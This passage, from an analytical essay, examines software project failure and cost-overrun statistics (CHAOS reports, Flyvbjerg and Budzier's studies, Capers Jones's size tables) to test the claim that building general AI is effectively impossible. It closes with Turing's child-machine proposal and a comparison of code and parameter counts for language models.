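The success rate would still have a problem even if Standish had published everything and sampled projects perfectly. Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) demonstrated this in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* by applying Standish's definitions to data on 1,211 real projects.

One organisation scored a 67% success rate because it inflated its budgets, so most of its projects came in below them. Landmark Graphics, which makes software for the oil and gas industry, forecast much more accurately but scored only 5.8%.

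The scores come out this way because Standish's test asks only which side of the estimate a project ended up on. For cost, a project passes if

actual cost ÷ estimated cost ≤ 1

and it doesn't matter how far the ratio is from 1. A manager who estimates $10 million for a project that costs $10.1 million has made an error of 1% and fails. A manager who estimates $20 million for the same project passes easily, although the estimate is nearly double the cost.

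Landmark's estimates were nearly always a little too low, so nearly all its projects failed the test. Eveleens and Verhoef calculated the score Landmark would have received if its errors had been the same size but in the opposite direction, so that a project that took 1.2 times its estimate would instead have had an estimate 1.2 times the actual figure. Landmark would then have scored 94.2%, even though its forecasts would have been exactly as accurate. The two scores add up to 100% because reversing the errors swaps the successes and the challenged projects.

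So any company can raise its success rate by padding its budgets, without building anything better or faster. Johnson told Hartmann in 2006 that some companies overstated their budgets to avoid failing, and that Standish had to watch for it. But he gave no rule for detecting a padded budget, and correcting for one would require knowing what an honest estimate would have been.

It is also unclear what success rate a competent industry should have. Imagine that companies' estimates are too low exactly as often as they are too high. On cost alone, half of their completed projects would pass. If time, cost and features varied independently, the share that passed all three tests would be

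0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

If projects always met all three targets or none, it would be 50%. So an industry with no tendency to underestimate could have a success rate anywhere in that range. In 1994, 16.2% of all projects were successful, or about 24% of those completed. That rate alone wouldn't show that anyone's estimates were systematically too low.

The three conditions seem to go together in Standish's later data. Between 2011 and 2015, 40% of projects were on time, and an average of 38% met all three conditions. Leaving out the failed projects, about 47% of completed ones were successful under the old definition. People usually quote the CHAOS success rates as evidence of a crisis, but 47% is close to the 50% that balanced estimates would produce. The companies may still have underestimated somewhat, because Standish's looser wording would let some slightly late projects pass.

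Varajão and Trigo argue that surveys can reach opposite conclusions depending on how they define success. Their own survey of 193 project managers found high levels of success, though the managers were rating their own projects.

### Can a cancelled project still be possible?

The success rate, the challenged rate and the average overruns all compare a result with an estimate, so they are measures, and poor ones, of how well companies predict time, cost and features. The failure rate is the only CHAOS figure about whether projects deliver anything people use. Since 2002 it has been around one in five, for a sample nobody outside Standish can check. It may be roughly right about how often organisations abandon software they commissioned for themselves.

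Even an accurate cancellation rate wouldn't show how often people attempt software that is impossible to build. In 1994 the Standish Group asked executives why projects were cancelled, and none of the ten reasons it listed was that the software was impossible to build. The most common answers were incomplete requirements (13.1%), too little involvement from users (12.4%) and a lack of resources (10.6%). Another 7.5% of answers were that the organisation no longer needed the system. The closest thing to a technical reason was "technology illiteracy" (4.3%), which refers to people's lack of knowledge.

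Standish's case studies are similar. The California Department of Motor Vehicles spent $45 million between 1987 and 1993 on a new system for driving licences and vehicle registrations before abandoning it. Standish blamed state politics, unclear objectives and poor planning, and remarked that there were much harder applications than driving licences. CONFIRM, a $165 million project by Marriott, Hilton, Budget Rent-A-Car and American Airlines to build a joint reservation system, also collapsed. Around the same time, Hyatt built a new reservation system for $15 million, under budget and ahead of schedule, so CONFIRM's collapse did not mean that such systems were too hard to build.

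The same organisation can also fail and then succeed. Johnson and Mulder describe a large European financial institution that tried to replace a 40-year-old system, once by writing a new one and once by buying a package, and lost many millions on both attempts. It then replaced the system gradually through small projects, which took several years but worked. A database of projects might record this history as two failures and a series of small successes, though the institution did replace its system.

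General AI differs from all these examples because nobody knows for certain how to build it. Standish's respondents were mostly attempting things other organisations had already done, such as accounting packages and order entry systems, so their cancellation rate includes very little of the risk that a project fails because it needs a discovery nobody has made. The risk for a single attempt at general AI could therefore be much higher than one in five, and the CHAOS reports can't show by how much.

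They can't support Kassan's "effectively zero" either, although one of Standish's numbers is close to it. Johnson and Mulder predict that a very complex $10 million project, written from scratch by a moderately skilled team, has a 1% chance of success, a 56% chance of being challenged and a 43% chance of failing. By their prediction, then, such a project would still be more likely than not to end with a working system.

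## What do better data show about overruns and cancellations?

A study can improve on the CHAOS reports by using written records instead of executives' answers and by explaining where the records came from. Bent Flyvbjerg, who had measured overruns on railways and roads, began doing this for IT projects with Alexander Budzier, a colleague at Oxford. IT projects include installing packages and equipment as well as writing software, but 72% of the projects in their first sample were for bespoke software, written for a particular customer.

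### A modest average and a few disasters

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared the budgets of 1,471 projects with their actual costs. The average overrun was 27%, a little below the figure of about 33% in the older surveys. But one project in six went over budget by 200% on average and took almost 70% longer than planned. Those projects add 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the others must have come in slightly under budget on average.

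For *Double Whammy* (2013), Budzier and Flyvbjerg approached about 200 companies, and the 20 that took part supplied 142 projects. Another 149 came from reports by government auditors in the US and the UK. The remaining 1,180 came from forms that US federal agencies file with the White House budget office. The researchers treated a federal project as finished once it had spent 90% of its budget, so some of those projects may have had plenty of work left. The rule also leaves out any project that finished for much less than planned, so it could push the average overrun either way.

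About 77% of the projects fell between 30% under budget and 48% over. These fit a bell curve with an average overrun of 3.6% and a standard deviation of 14.8 percentage points. Another 17% of projects went more than 48% over budget, and their average overrun was 197%. If every project followed the bell curve, fewer than one in ten billion would double in cost. Statisticians call this pattern a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are far more common than under a bell curve.

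In *Overspend?* (2012), Budzier and Flyvbjerg found a similar pattern in 1,355 public-sector projects, which on average had a budget of $130 million and took 35 months. The typical project had no cost overrun and finished 24% late. But 18% of projects went more than 25% over budget, and the median overrun in that group was 130%.

About half of the public-sector projects had also lost funding, with an average cut of 75%. A project that loses most of its funding will come in far under its original budget, whatever it delivers.

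The best-known example in the 2011 article, by contrast, makes the overrun look bigger than it was. Levi Strauss budgeted less than $5 million for a new business system and later took a $192.5 million charge against its earnings. Much of the damage came from disruption to the business, including the week-long closure of its three American distribution centres. That is a good reason to worry about IT projects, but it doesn't mean the software cost almost 40 times its estimate.

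### The 2022 study

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses a larger sample of 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. Half of the sample came from companies. The researchers asked 367 companies for records and 29 agreed. Some of these were consultancies or software suppliers with records on many clients, so this half covers 872 firms. The other half came from 104 US government agencies through freedom of information requests. The most common projects were systems for managing supply chains, business resources and staff.

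The researchers had both an estimated and an actual cost for 4,677 projects. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, so the typical project was on budget. The mean ratio was 1.8, an average overrun of 80%. (The paper calls the ratio itself the "cost overrun", so a careless reader could make the same mistake as with Standish's 189%.)

A few extreme projects raise the mean far above the median. The worst, a job to customise workflow software, had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times as much. That job adds about 6 percentage points to the mean overrun of all 4,677 projects.

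The paper puts 26.5% of observations in the tail, meaning that they cost more than twice their estimates. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023) explain in *Author's clarification* that this is a percentage of the 1,870 projects that went over budget, 495 of which were in the tail. Of all 4,677 projects, about 11% cost more than twice their estimates, and only 40% went over budget.

These numbers probably make IT projects look somewhat better than they are because, as the researchers point out, companies that keep good records and are willing to share them may also manage their projects better. Still, other researchers have found the same lopsided pattern. Budzier and Flyvbjerg cite an analysis by Eveleens and Verhoef of 867 projects at one organisation, where the median project came in 38% under budget but the average overrun was 286%.

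### How fat is the tail?

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law fits the projects that more than doubled in cost. Among those projects,

share costing more than x times the estimate = (x ÷ 2)^−1.3

For example, the share costing more than ten times the estimate is 5^−1.3, or about 12%. The table gives results for other values of x, and its last column converts them to shares of all 4,677 projects.

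| Actual cost | Share of projects that more than doubled | Share of all projects |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2 times the estimate | 100% | 10.6% |
| Over 4 times | 41% | 4.3% |
| Over 10 times | 12% | 1.3% |
| Over 20 times | 5% | 0.5% |
| Over 100 times | 0.6% | 0.07% |

Under this formula, 41% of the projects that pass any given multiple of their estimated cost also pass twice that multiple. Of those that pass 4 times the estimate, 41% pass 8 times, and 41% of those pass 16 times. Under a bell curve, that share would shrink rapidly as the multiple grew. So a manager whose project has already cost four times its estimate can't assume that the cost won't rise much further.

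The formula implies that projects in the tail cost 8.7 times their estimates on average. If 11% of projects are in the tail and the rest cost about 1.0 times their estimates on average, the overall mean is about 1.8 times the estimate, which matches what the researchers found.

The exponent describes how common overruns of different sizes are across many projects, so it would be a mistake to use it to predict how one project's costs will grow. In their earlier working paper, Budzier and Flyvbjerg advised managers of a project that is 20% over budget at the halfway point to expect an overrun of 540%, because 20 to the power of 2.1 is about 540. The same calculation with 20% written as 0.2 gives a final overrun of about 3%.

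Fat tails can also make averages unreliable. With an exponent of 1.3, the distribution has a finite mean but an infinite variance. At 1 or less, the mean is infinite too, so a sample's average tends to keep growing as the sample does. The data contain even more projects beyond ten times the estimate than the formula predicts. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted only the projects above a cut-off, the exponent fell below 1 for cut-offs between 7.1 and 18.8 times the estimate. They concluded that the average cost overrun for IT projects does not exist.

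I don't think the data can establish that.

Whether a mean exists depends on the far end of the tail, and for cut-offs above 18.8 the exponent was no longer below 1. Very few projects are that far out, so the estimates there are uncertain. Costs also have a ceiling, because nobody can spend more than they can raise. The more modest conclusion is that the average depends heavily on a handful of projects, so another sample could give a very different average.

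Delays have a much thinner tail than cost overruns. Among the 962 projects with data on duration, the equivalent exponent is 2.3 for those at least 8% late. Of those, about 24% took more than twice as long as planned, but only 0.6% took more than ten times as long. Forecasters therefore have less reason to expect an extreme surprise in a project's finish date than in its cost.

### How one fault could spread

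Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. If one component needs a redesign, the components that rely on it may need changes too, and so may the components that rely on those. They compare this to a forest fire started by lightning, which can burn a huge area in dense forest but only a small one if it strikes an isolated clump of trees.

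They tested the idea with a simulation of a project with 300 components, each expected to cost one unit. About half the components had no links to others, and most of the rest had between one and five. One component had links to 25 others, and another to 75. In each run, the computer picked one component at random and gave it an extra cost of between 0.1 and 280 units. Every component that depended on it then incurred the same extra cost, and so on down the chain.

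Suppose a project is estimated to cost 300 units, and each component affected by a fault adds 60. If the faulty component has no links, the project costs 360 units, a 20% overrun. If 75 other components depend on it, the project costs 300 + 76 × 60 = 4,860 units, over 16 times the estimate, even if the fault spreads no further.

After 5,000 runs, a power law fitted the most expensive simulated projects, with an exponent close to the one in the real data. The mechanism can therefore produce a fat tail, even though the initial faults don't have one. But the simulated tail began at about 29 times the estimate, while the real one began at twice the estimate. Roughly one in six simulated projects was in that tail, whereas the formula for the real data puts only about 0.3% of projects beyond 29 times the estimate. Extreme overruns may be so much more common in the simulation because it has no managers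 who could contain a fault. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the mechanism on real projects.

The idea resembles Lanier's complaint that software breaks before it bends. If the idea is right, a program's line count is a poor guide to how badly the project could go, because the links between the program's parts matter too.

### Is IT riskier than other kinds of project?

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and three others, compares IT with 22 other types of project. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026), by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, reports results for the same 11,011 projects, including 5,360 IT projects. Some of these results are below.

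| Project type | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |
| Roads | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 233% | 52% |

A smaller share of IT projects than rail projects run more than 50% over budget, but the average overrun for IT projects is almost twice as high because their worst overruns are so large. According to a summary of the 2025 paper by Percival, in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, the IT projects that went more than 50% over budget overran by 453% on average.

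Percival also reports a tail exponent of 0.92 for IT, the only one of the 23 project types at or below 1. The comparable figure from the 2022 paper is 1.3, rather than the 2.3 it reports, because the two papers use different conventions. The 2022 exponent measures how quickly the height of the curve falls as cost rises, while the 2025 exponent measures how quickly the share of projects beyond each cost falls, which is always smaller by one.

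The remaining difference probably depends on where the tail starts. An exponent of 0.92 can't describe every project that went over budget, because it would put 69% of them more than 50% over. In Percival's figures, 41% of IT projects went over budget and 18% went more than 50% over, so the actual share is about 44%. An exponent of 0.92 could still describe the far end of the tail, where the 2022 paper also found exponents below 1. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites the 2022 results as evidence of an exponent of 1 or less in the tail. But the 0.92 estimate and the 2022 results don't independently confirm each other, because the same team gathered both sets of data and they probably overlap a lot.

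### Bespoke work and hasty decisions

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* reviews four older explanations for the risk: IT is an immature field, software is intangible, its goals are often vague, and the people affected resist change. The data neither prove these explanations nor rule them out. The paper then suggests two more, that organisations build too much from scratch and that they make hasty decisions.

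The argument for using standard parts is that they let a builder repeat something that already works. A solar farm is made of thousands of identical panels, while a nuclear power plant is usually a one-off. To test this, Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines with all other project types. The four modular types had an average overrun of 12%, against 54% for the others, and extreme overruns were much rarer among them.

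However, those four types also had the lowest average overruns, and the researchers classified them after ranking all 23. They had no accepted way to measure how modular a project is, so the results could have influenced the classification. More than half of the projects in the other group were IT projects, which may account for much of that group's fat tail.

In the earlier public-sector study, by contrast, Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that about a quarter of standard software projects had extreme overruns, compared with 18% of bespoke ones. This doesn't refute the explanation, because installing a standard package can still involve a lot of custom work, as it did at Levi Strauss. But buying a finished product doesn't guarantee a predictable project.

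### Projects that never finished

The 2022 data leave out cancelled projects because organisations rarely track their final results. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the record would be worse with them included. Including them would lower the share of projects that delivered something, but it might not raise the average overrun, because spending stops when a project is cancelled.

For example, in 1996 the British government awarded a £1 billion contract for a system to pay benefits to 17 million people through post offices. It abandoned the project three years later, when the system was forecast to be three years late with a 30% overrun. An overrun of that size would be unremarkable in the 2022 data, even though the project failed completely.

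Evidence on how often software projects overrun or are cancelled comes mostly from surveys. *A replicated survey of IT software project failures* found that most projects deliver, even when cancelled projects are counted. It used web surveys of IT departments around the world, which the software researchers El Emam and Koru ran in 2005 and again in 2007. Asking the same questions twice makes it less likely that the result came from one odd sample, but departments still chose whether to reply.

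Budzier and Flyvbjerg list several other estimates. Capers Jones, the consultant whose failure rates Kassan used, gave overall cancellation rates of 13%, 24% and 29% in different years. A 2003 survey of project managers classed 9% of 421 projects as failures, and interviews about 36 projects at 11 organisations gave a rate of 5%. Managers may be reluctant to report their own failures, which could explain why the last two figures are so low. Standish's figure of about one in five is within this range.

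Some surveys give higher numbers because they measure the share of respondents who report cancellations rather than the share of projects cancelled. In ITPro's *IT project failure rife, survey finds*, 43.3% of almost 400 IT professionals said that their organisation had recently cancelled projects. If every organisation ran ten projects and each had a 5% chance of cancellation, about 40% of organisations would cancel at least one.

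The most common reason given for cancelling a project was that the needs of the business had changed (29.9%), followed by failure to deliver as promised (23.4%). Only 13.2% blamed going over budget. As in Standish's 1994 survey, many cancellations had little to do with whether anyone could build the software.

A rough forecast for an ordinary IT project can combine the evidence on cancellations and overruns. If one project in five never delivers and the rest turn out like those in the 2022 data, then of 100 projects, 20 would deliver nothing, 48 would finish on or under budget, 24 would go over budget without doubling in cost, and 8 would more than double in cost. About one of those 8 would cost more than ten times its estimate.

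A cost overrun is more likely to force cancellation when a project is very expensive, as an attempt at general AI might be. A large company can pay for a $1 million project that ends up costing $10 million, but perhaps nobody could pay for a $100 billion project that turned out to need $1 trillion. Its backers would have to cancel it, so it would not appear in data on completed projects.

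## Do larger software projects fail more often, and how far can the trend be extended?

Kassan's claim that about two in three projects of 100,000 function points fail comes from Capers Jones, who published a table of outcomes by size in a 1995 book. *Conflict and Litigation Between Software Clients and Developers* (Jones, 2000) reprints the table. The version below combines early and on-time projects.

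| Function points | Early or on time | Delayed | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 1.9% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 5.7% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 80.8% | 11.8% | 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 62.0% | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 23.8% | 48.0% |
| 100,000 | 13.7% | 21.3% | 65.0% |

So "two in three" is a cancellation rate. The remaining third of the largest projects deliver something, though usually late.

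### Where Jones got his numbers

Jones ran a consultancy, and he compares consultants to physicians because clients mostly call them when something is wrong. Companies are also more likely to pay for outside help when a troubled project is huge than when it is tiny. His sample could therefore exaggerate both how often projects fail and how steeply the failure rate rises with project size. He wrote in 2000 that the industry had no objective public data on cancellation rates by size, apart from tables in books, some of which might contradict each other.

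Jones's table doesn't seem to be a simple count of projects. From 10 function points upwards, every cancellation and delay rate is a multiple of one sixth of a percentage point. Averaging round percentages for six kinds of software would produce that pattern, and another table in the same document covers six kinds. The round percentages may summarise real records or may be an expert's estimates.

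The "average" cancellation rate of 23.8% in Jones's bottom row weights the six project sizes equally, as if there were as many giant projects as tiny ones. Budzier and Flyvbjerg attribute an overall rate of 24% to Jones, which seems to be this average rather than the share of all projects that organisations cancel.

Jones has given other rates for large systems elsewhere. The table has 48% of projects cancelled at 10,000 function points, but *Early Sizing and Early Risk Analysis for Software Projects* says that about 35% of systems above that size are never completed, and *Software PM and PM software* says that "over 20 percent" of systems that size or larger fail or are cancelled. The periods and definitions may differ, but a forecaster can't treat any of these figures as a precise measurement.

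Budzier and Flyvbjerg object that the patterns in Jones's data become unstable above 10,000 function points, and that different counting methods can give sizes that differ by up to 100% for the same project. Estimates for Windows show how rough the sizes are. Jones put it at roughly 100,000 function points, his later tool gave 202,150 for Windows 7, and Kassan's conversion gives 320,000. Some of the difference comes from comparing different versions. But by any of these counts, Windows, one of the world's most widely used programs, is at least as big as the projects in Jones's riskiest class.

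### Studies that explain their methods

Chris Sauer, Andrew Gemino and Blaize Horner Reich studied project size in *The Impact of Size and Volatility on IT Project Performance* (2007). They invited project managers registered with the British newspaper Computer Weekly to describe the last project they had completed or abandoned (Gemino, Reich and Sauer 2007, *Beyond Chaos*). Managers asked about their latest project have less room to pick memorable disasters, although they may flatter their own work. Of 804 people who replied, 412 gave usable answers. Two thirds of the projects they described came close to their targets for budget, schedule and scope.

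In *How many of your IT projects fail?*, Vinson (2007) summarizes findings that a project's risk of underperforming rose with effort in person-months. The risk had no correlation with budget and hardly any with duration, and team size mattered only for very large teams. Projects that changed their manager or sponsor more than once had more than a 50% risk of underperforming.

Effort may predict trouble better than budget because a budget can include a lot of expensive equipment that is easy to install. Bisaccia (2014), in *Alvarez & Marsal*, makes this point and says a 2007 study, apparently the same one, found that projects above 2,400 person-months were virtually guaranteed to miss their budget and schedule. That finding must depend on few cases. The 412 projects averaged 201.5 person-months, or about 83,000 in total, so at most 34 could have been that large, even if the others had taken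 no effort. The researchers had also dropped six projects, mostly for having extreme budgets or lasting more than five years.

Magne Jørgensen, who had helped to trace the 189% figure, found no steady decline with size. Jørgensen (2018), in *Do Agile Methods Work for Large Software Projects?*, surveyed people at a seminar in Oslo and got usable answers about 101 projects. An "acceptable" project had to be at least acceptable on cost, time and benefits to the client. Combining his results for different methods of working gives these rates:

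| Budget | Projects | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Under €1 million | 48 | 65% |
| €1–10 million | 26 | 35% |
| Over €10 million | 27 | 56% |

How people worked seemed to matter more than the budget. Agile teams deliver software in small pieces and revise their plans as they go. Among the largest projects, 67% of the agile ones were acceptable, compared with none of the others. But only nine medium or large projects weren't agile, and Jørgensen warns that more competent teams may have been more likely to choose agile methods. He also relied on respondents' opinions, and clients rated projects more generously than suppliers did.

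In their large 2022 study of cost overruns, Flyvbjerg and colleagues split the projects into three equal groups by estimated cost and found no significant difference between the groups' fat tails (p = 0.863). Short, medium and long projects didn't differ significantly either. However, the median estimate was only about $700,000, so the group of "large" projects mixes fairly ordinary ones with a few very large ones. In SE Radio's *Jürgen Laartz and Alexander Budzier on Why Large IT Projects Fail* (2016), Laartz said that he and Budzier had found no effect of size on the probability of failure. But the 2022 paper cites earlier research by McKinsey and Oxford in which large IT projects overran by 45% on average, compared with 27% in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's 2011 sample.

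These results don't necessarily contradict Jones, who counted cancellations. The 2022 data leave out cancelled projects, so the large projects in them could look ordinary because organisations had already cancelled the worst ones.

### Two percent of what?

The CHAOS reports do give failure rates by size. The Standish Group printed two tables in its 2015 report, and readers can easily confuse them. One gives the outcomes for each size of project:

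| Size | Successful | Challenged | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Large | 11% | 59% | 30% |
| Medium | 12% | 62% | 26% |
| Moderate | 24% | 64% | 12% |
| Small | 61% | 32% | 7% |

The other table breaks down the projects with each outcome by size, and its "grand" row has 2% in the "successful" column. Each column should add up to 100%. The successful column does (2 + 6 + 9 + 21 + 62), though the challenged column adds up to 98%. The 2% therefore means that 2% of successful projects were grand, not that 2% of grand projects succeeded.

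Converting one into the other requires the overall success, challenged and failure rates, which averaged 28.8%, 52.4% and 18.8% between 2011 and 2015. For 1,000 projects:

| Outcome | All projects | Share that were grand | Grand projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 288 | 2% | 5.8 |
| Challenged | 524 | 7% | 36.7 |
| Failed | 188 | 17% | 32.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 74.4 |

The success rate for grand projects is therefore 5.8 ÷ 74.4, or about 8%. Standish printed 6%, but rounding can explain the difference. If the 2% was really 1.5%, for example, the rate would be 5.9%.

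*Key Lessons from Standish's 2015 Chaos Report* (2015), an article for software teams, says that small projects are more likely to succeed "by a factor of at least 10, up to 30". The 10 is right, since 61 ÷ 6 is about 10, but the 30 seems to come from dividing 62 by 2 in the wrong table.

Confusingly, the same report also gives an actual success rate of 2%, for projects that were both large and complex. Of those projects, 42% were challenged and 56% failed.

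The failure column matters more to Kassan's argument than the success column. The failure rate rises from 7% for small projects to 43% for grand ones, and Jones also finds that larger projects fail more often. Standish keeps its methods secret, so the exact rates are doubtful, but the whole trend is unlikely to be an artefact. Larger projects need more people and more time, and Jones's average schedule grows from 10 months at 100 function points to 74 months at 100,000. Over a much longer schedule, a sponsor is more likely to leave or the business to change its plans. Premise 2, that larger projects are more likely to fail, is probably true for projects planned and built as a single effort.

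### From 100,000 function points to 8 trillion

Jones's table covers five tenfold increases in size, and it would take almost eight more to reach the 8 trillion function points of Kassan's brain program. Most real projects are much smaller than those at the upper end of the table. QSM's *Are Your Software Projects Too Small?* describes a benchmark of more than 600 recent business projects. Of those measured in function points, half were no larger than about 149 function points.

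One way to justify "effectively zero" is to assume that a program works only if every part works, and that each part succeeds or fails independently. If the chance of success for one part is p, then for n parts

chance of success = pⁿ

This falls towards zero very quickly. Jones's cancellation rate for a project of one function point is 0.25%, so p would be 0.9975. The model then makes these predictions for larger projects:

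| Function points | Cancelled, according to Jones | Cancelled, according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 7% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 48% | All but 1 in 74 billion |

The model is accurate at 10 function points but predicts far too low a completion rate at 10,000, where Jones says about half of projects are completed. It also implies that a program as large as Windows would not have been completed.

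Other ways of extending Jones's table give wildly different answers. The odds of cancellation at 100,000 function points are 65 to 35, twice the odds at 10,000. The previous tenfold increase in size had multiplied the odds by 3.6. A forecaster could continue either trend, or assume that the rate levels off:

| Assumption beyond 100,000 function points | Chance of completing the brain program |
|---|---|
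| Cancellation rate stays at 65% | 35% |
| Odds of cancellation double with each tenfold increase | 0.2% |
| Odds multiply by 3.6 with each tenfold increase | 0.002% |
| Every block of 100,000 function points must independently succeed | A decimal point followed by 36 million zeros |

Jones's data can't settle which row is right, because the rows differ only at sizes nobody has tried. The failure statistics therefore don't establish that the chance of success is "effectively zero". Still, even a 0.2% chance would put off most investors, and a program that large might be impossible for reasons unrelated to the trend, such as too few programmers in the world.

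### Why big programs can work

The independent-parts model fails partly because programmers get more than one attempt. Suppose a program has 100,000 parts and programmers get each part right 99% of the time. The chance of getting them all right on the first attempt is 0.99^100,000, which has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. Now suppose they notice every mistake and can make up to five attempts at each part. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a part is still wrong after five is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion, and the chance that the whole program is right is 99.999%. Real programmers miss some mistakes and repeat others, but testing and repairing the parts still makes success far more likely than it would be with a single attempt.

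A program can also be useful while some of its parts are broken. In Jones's worst-case scenario for a project of 10,000 function points, the finished software might contain 6,000 bugs, 1,200 of them serious. Its owners might need another year before they could use it successfully, but they would not have to throw it away.

Modularity helps too, because it limits how far a fault can spread. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite research finding that loosening the connections between modules can reduce a project's risk.

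Finally, large programs usually start small. In an example from Jones's forecasting tool, a team plans a program of 10,000 function points, ships it with 7,200, and has 25,000 after ten years of additions, so no single project had to deliver all 25,000. Similarly, Coding Horror's *The Long, Dismal History of Software Project Failure* quotes Standish's chairman, Jim Johnson, as saying that the CHAOS results improved after 1994 mainly because projects had "gotten a lot smaller".

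### Linux, Google and Westpac

The largest codebases grew in this way. Linus Torvalds released the first version of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, in 1991 with about 10,000 lines of code. By 2025 it had about 40 million, the same number Kassan gave for Windows. Google keeps the code for most of its products in one shared repository, and in 2016 its engineers Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg reported that it held about two billion lines. At 125 lines per function point, that is 16 million function points, or 160 times Jones's largest class.

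A sceptic can fairly reply that neither codebase was a single project with one specification. Nobody promised in 1991 to deliver 40 million lines of Linux by a certain date, and Google's repository holds many programs that don't all need to work together. The two codebases are therefore weak evidence about the success rate of giant planned projects. They are also hand-picked successes, and programmers have abandoned plenty of other software that started small.

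The Australian bank Westpac tried the planned approach. According to a passage from *Rapid Development* quoted by Coding Horror, the bank began a five-year, $85 million project in 1988 to redefine its information systems. Three years later it had spent $150 million and produced little. It cancelled the project and eliminated 500 development jobs.

But the sceptic's reply also weakens Kassan's argument. If the risk comes from committing to one enormous specification, we shouldn't extrapolate from the size of the finished system. Kassan would have to show that people can't build general AI in stages, with each stage working well enough to justify the next. A simulated cortex might be impossible to build this way, if a tenth of one does nothing useful. Google's two billion lines of code are only 1/500,000 of the program he imagined, so they don't show that anyone could write it, even gradually.

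## Is a trained AI system a large software project?

Perhaps nobody has to write such a program. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested this right after estimating how long writing one would take. He wanted a machine that could do well in the imitation game, in which a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected engineers to build good enough computers and thought the main problem was programming them.

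He would have been surprised if the machine needed more than about a billion binary digits of storage, half of what he gave for the 11th edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day himself, so he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might do the job. The numbers fit together:

60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 billion digits

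This allows for no weekends or holidays. At 250 working days a year, the total would be only 750 million digits. It also assumes that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

Sixty people working for fifty years is 36,000 person-months. According to Bisaccia, projects that took more than a fifteenth of that effort were virtually guaranteed to miss their budgets and schedules. But the program would be fairly small. A billion binary digits is 125 million bytes, or about 3 million lines at Kurzweil's 40 characters a line. That is about 25,000 function points, less than a tenth the size of Windows. The conversion is rough because programmers in 1950 wrote machine code. The program Kassan imagined would be about 320 million times as long.

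Turing remarked that "some more expeditious method seems desirable", and proposed that instead of writing a program for an adult mind, people could write one for a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program would be short. He didn't expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, but hoped it would be quicker, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it.

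Turing taught one machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. He also saw that a pupil learns very little from each reward or punishment. Language models mostly avoid this problem because the text they train on supplies the right answer for every next word. A book of 100,000 words provides about 100,000 corrections without a teacher.

### From 200 lines to 175 billion parameters

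A language model's size as software depends on whether one counts the code for the training procedure, all the code a company needs to run that procedure at full scale, or the resulting parameters.

*microgpt*, a February 2026 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, presents a 200-line Python script that trains a small language model on about 32,000 first names. The script takes about a minute to run on a laptop and then generates names such as "kamon" and "vialan". Karpathy says that it contains the full algorithm and that everything else in a system like ChatGPT is "just efficiency". At 125 lines per function point, the script has 1.6 function points.

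*nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes a more practical program by Karpathy. It has about 8,000 lines, or 64 function points, and includes a web page for chatting with the finished model. For about $100 of rented computing, it can train a model that holds an almost coherent conversation. But it relies on PyTorch, a much larger library that does the arithmetic of training on graphics chips. OpenNN's *Source lines of code* counts 920,576 lines in PyTorch's core, leaving out the tests and the Python layer. OpenNN is a rival library, so its makers benefit if PyTorch looks bloated, but they list the folders they counted, so anyone can repeat the count.

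TensorFlow, a similar library from Google, has 4,382,170 lines according to Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source code. OpenNN counts 1,792,182 because it includes only the core. Two reasonable counts of the same library can therefore differ by a factor of 2.4, even without counting parameters.

An AI company also needs code to collect and filter text, spread a training run over thousands of chips, and serve the finished model to millions of people. The leading labs keep most of this code private. If it totaled 10 million lines, it would have 80,000 function points, a quarter as many as Windows.

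| What counts as the program | Size | Function points | Compared with Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's script | 200 lines | 1.6 | 1/200,000 |
| nanochat | 8,000 lines | 64 | 1/5,000 |
| PyTorch's core | 920,576 lines | 7,400 | 1/43 |
| All of TensorFlow | 4,382,170 lines | 35,000 | 1/9 |
| GPT-3's parameters | 175 billion numbers | | 4,375 times, at one line each |

According to Jones's table, organisations almost never cancel projects the size of the script, but they cancel more than half of those the size of TensorFlow. The table doesn't cover projects close to the size in the bottom row.

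The bottom row also has very little to do with how much anyone wrote. Two settings determine most of the size of the model in Karpathy's script: the number of layers, L, and the width of each layer, n. Adding up the parts of the model gives

parameters = 12 × L × n² + 70 × n

The script has one layer and a width of 16, which gives 3,072 + 1,120 = 4,192 parameters. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Typing those two numbers into the script would raise the count to about 174 billion without changing the script's length of 200 lines.

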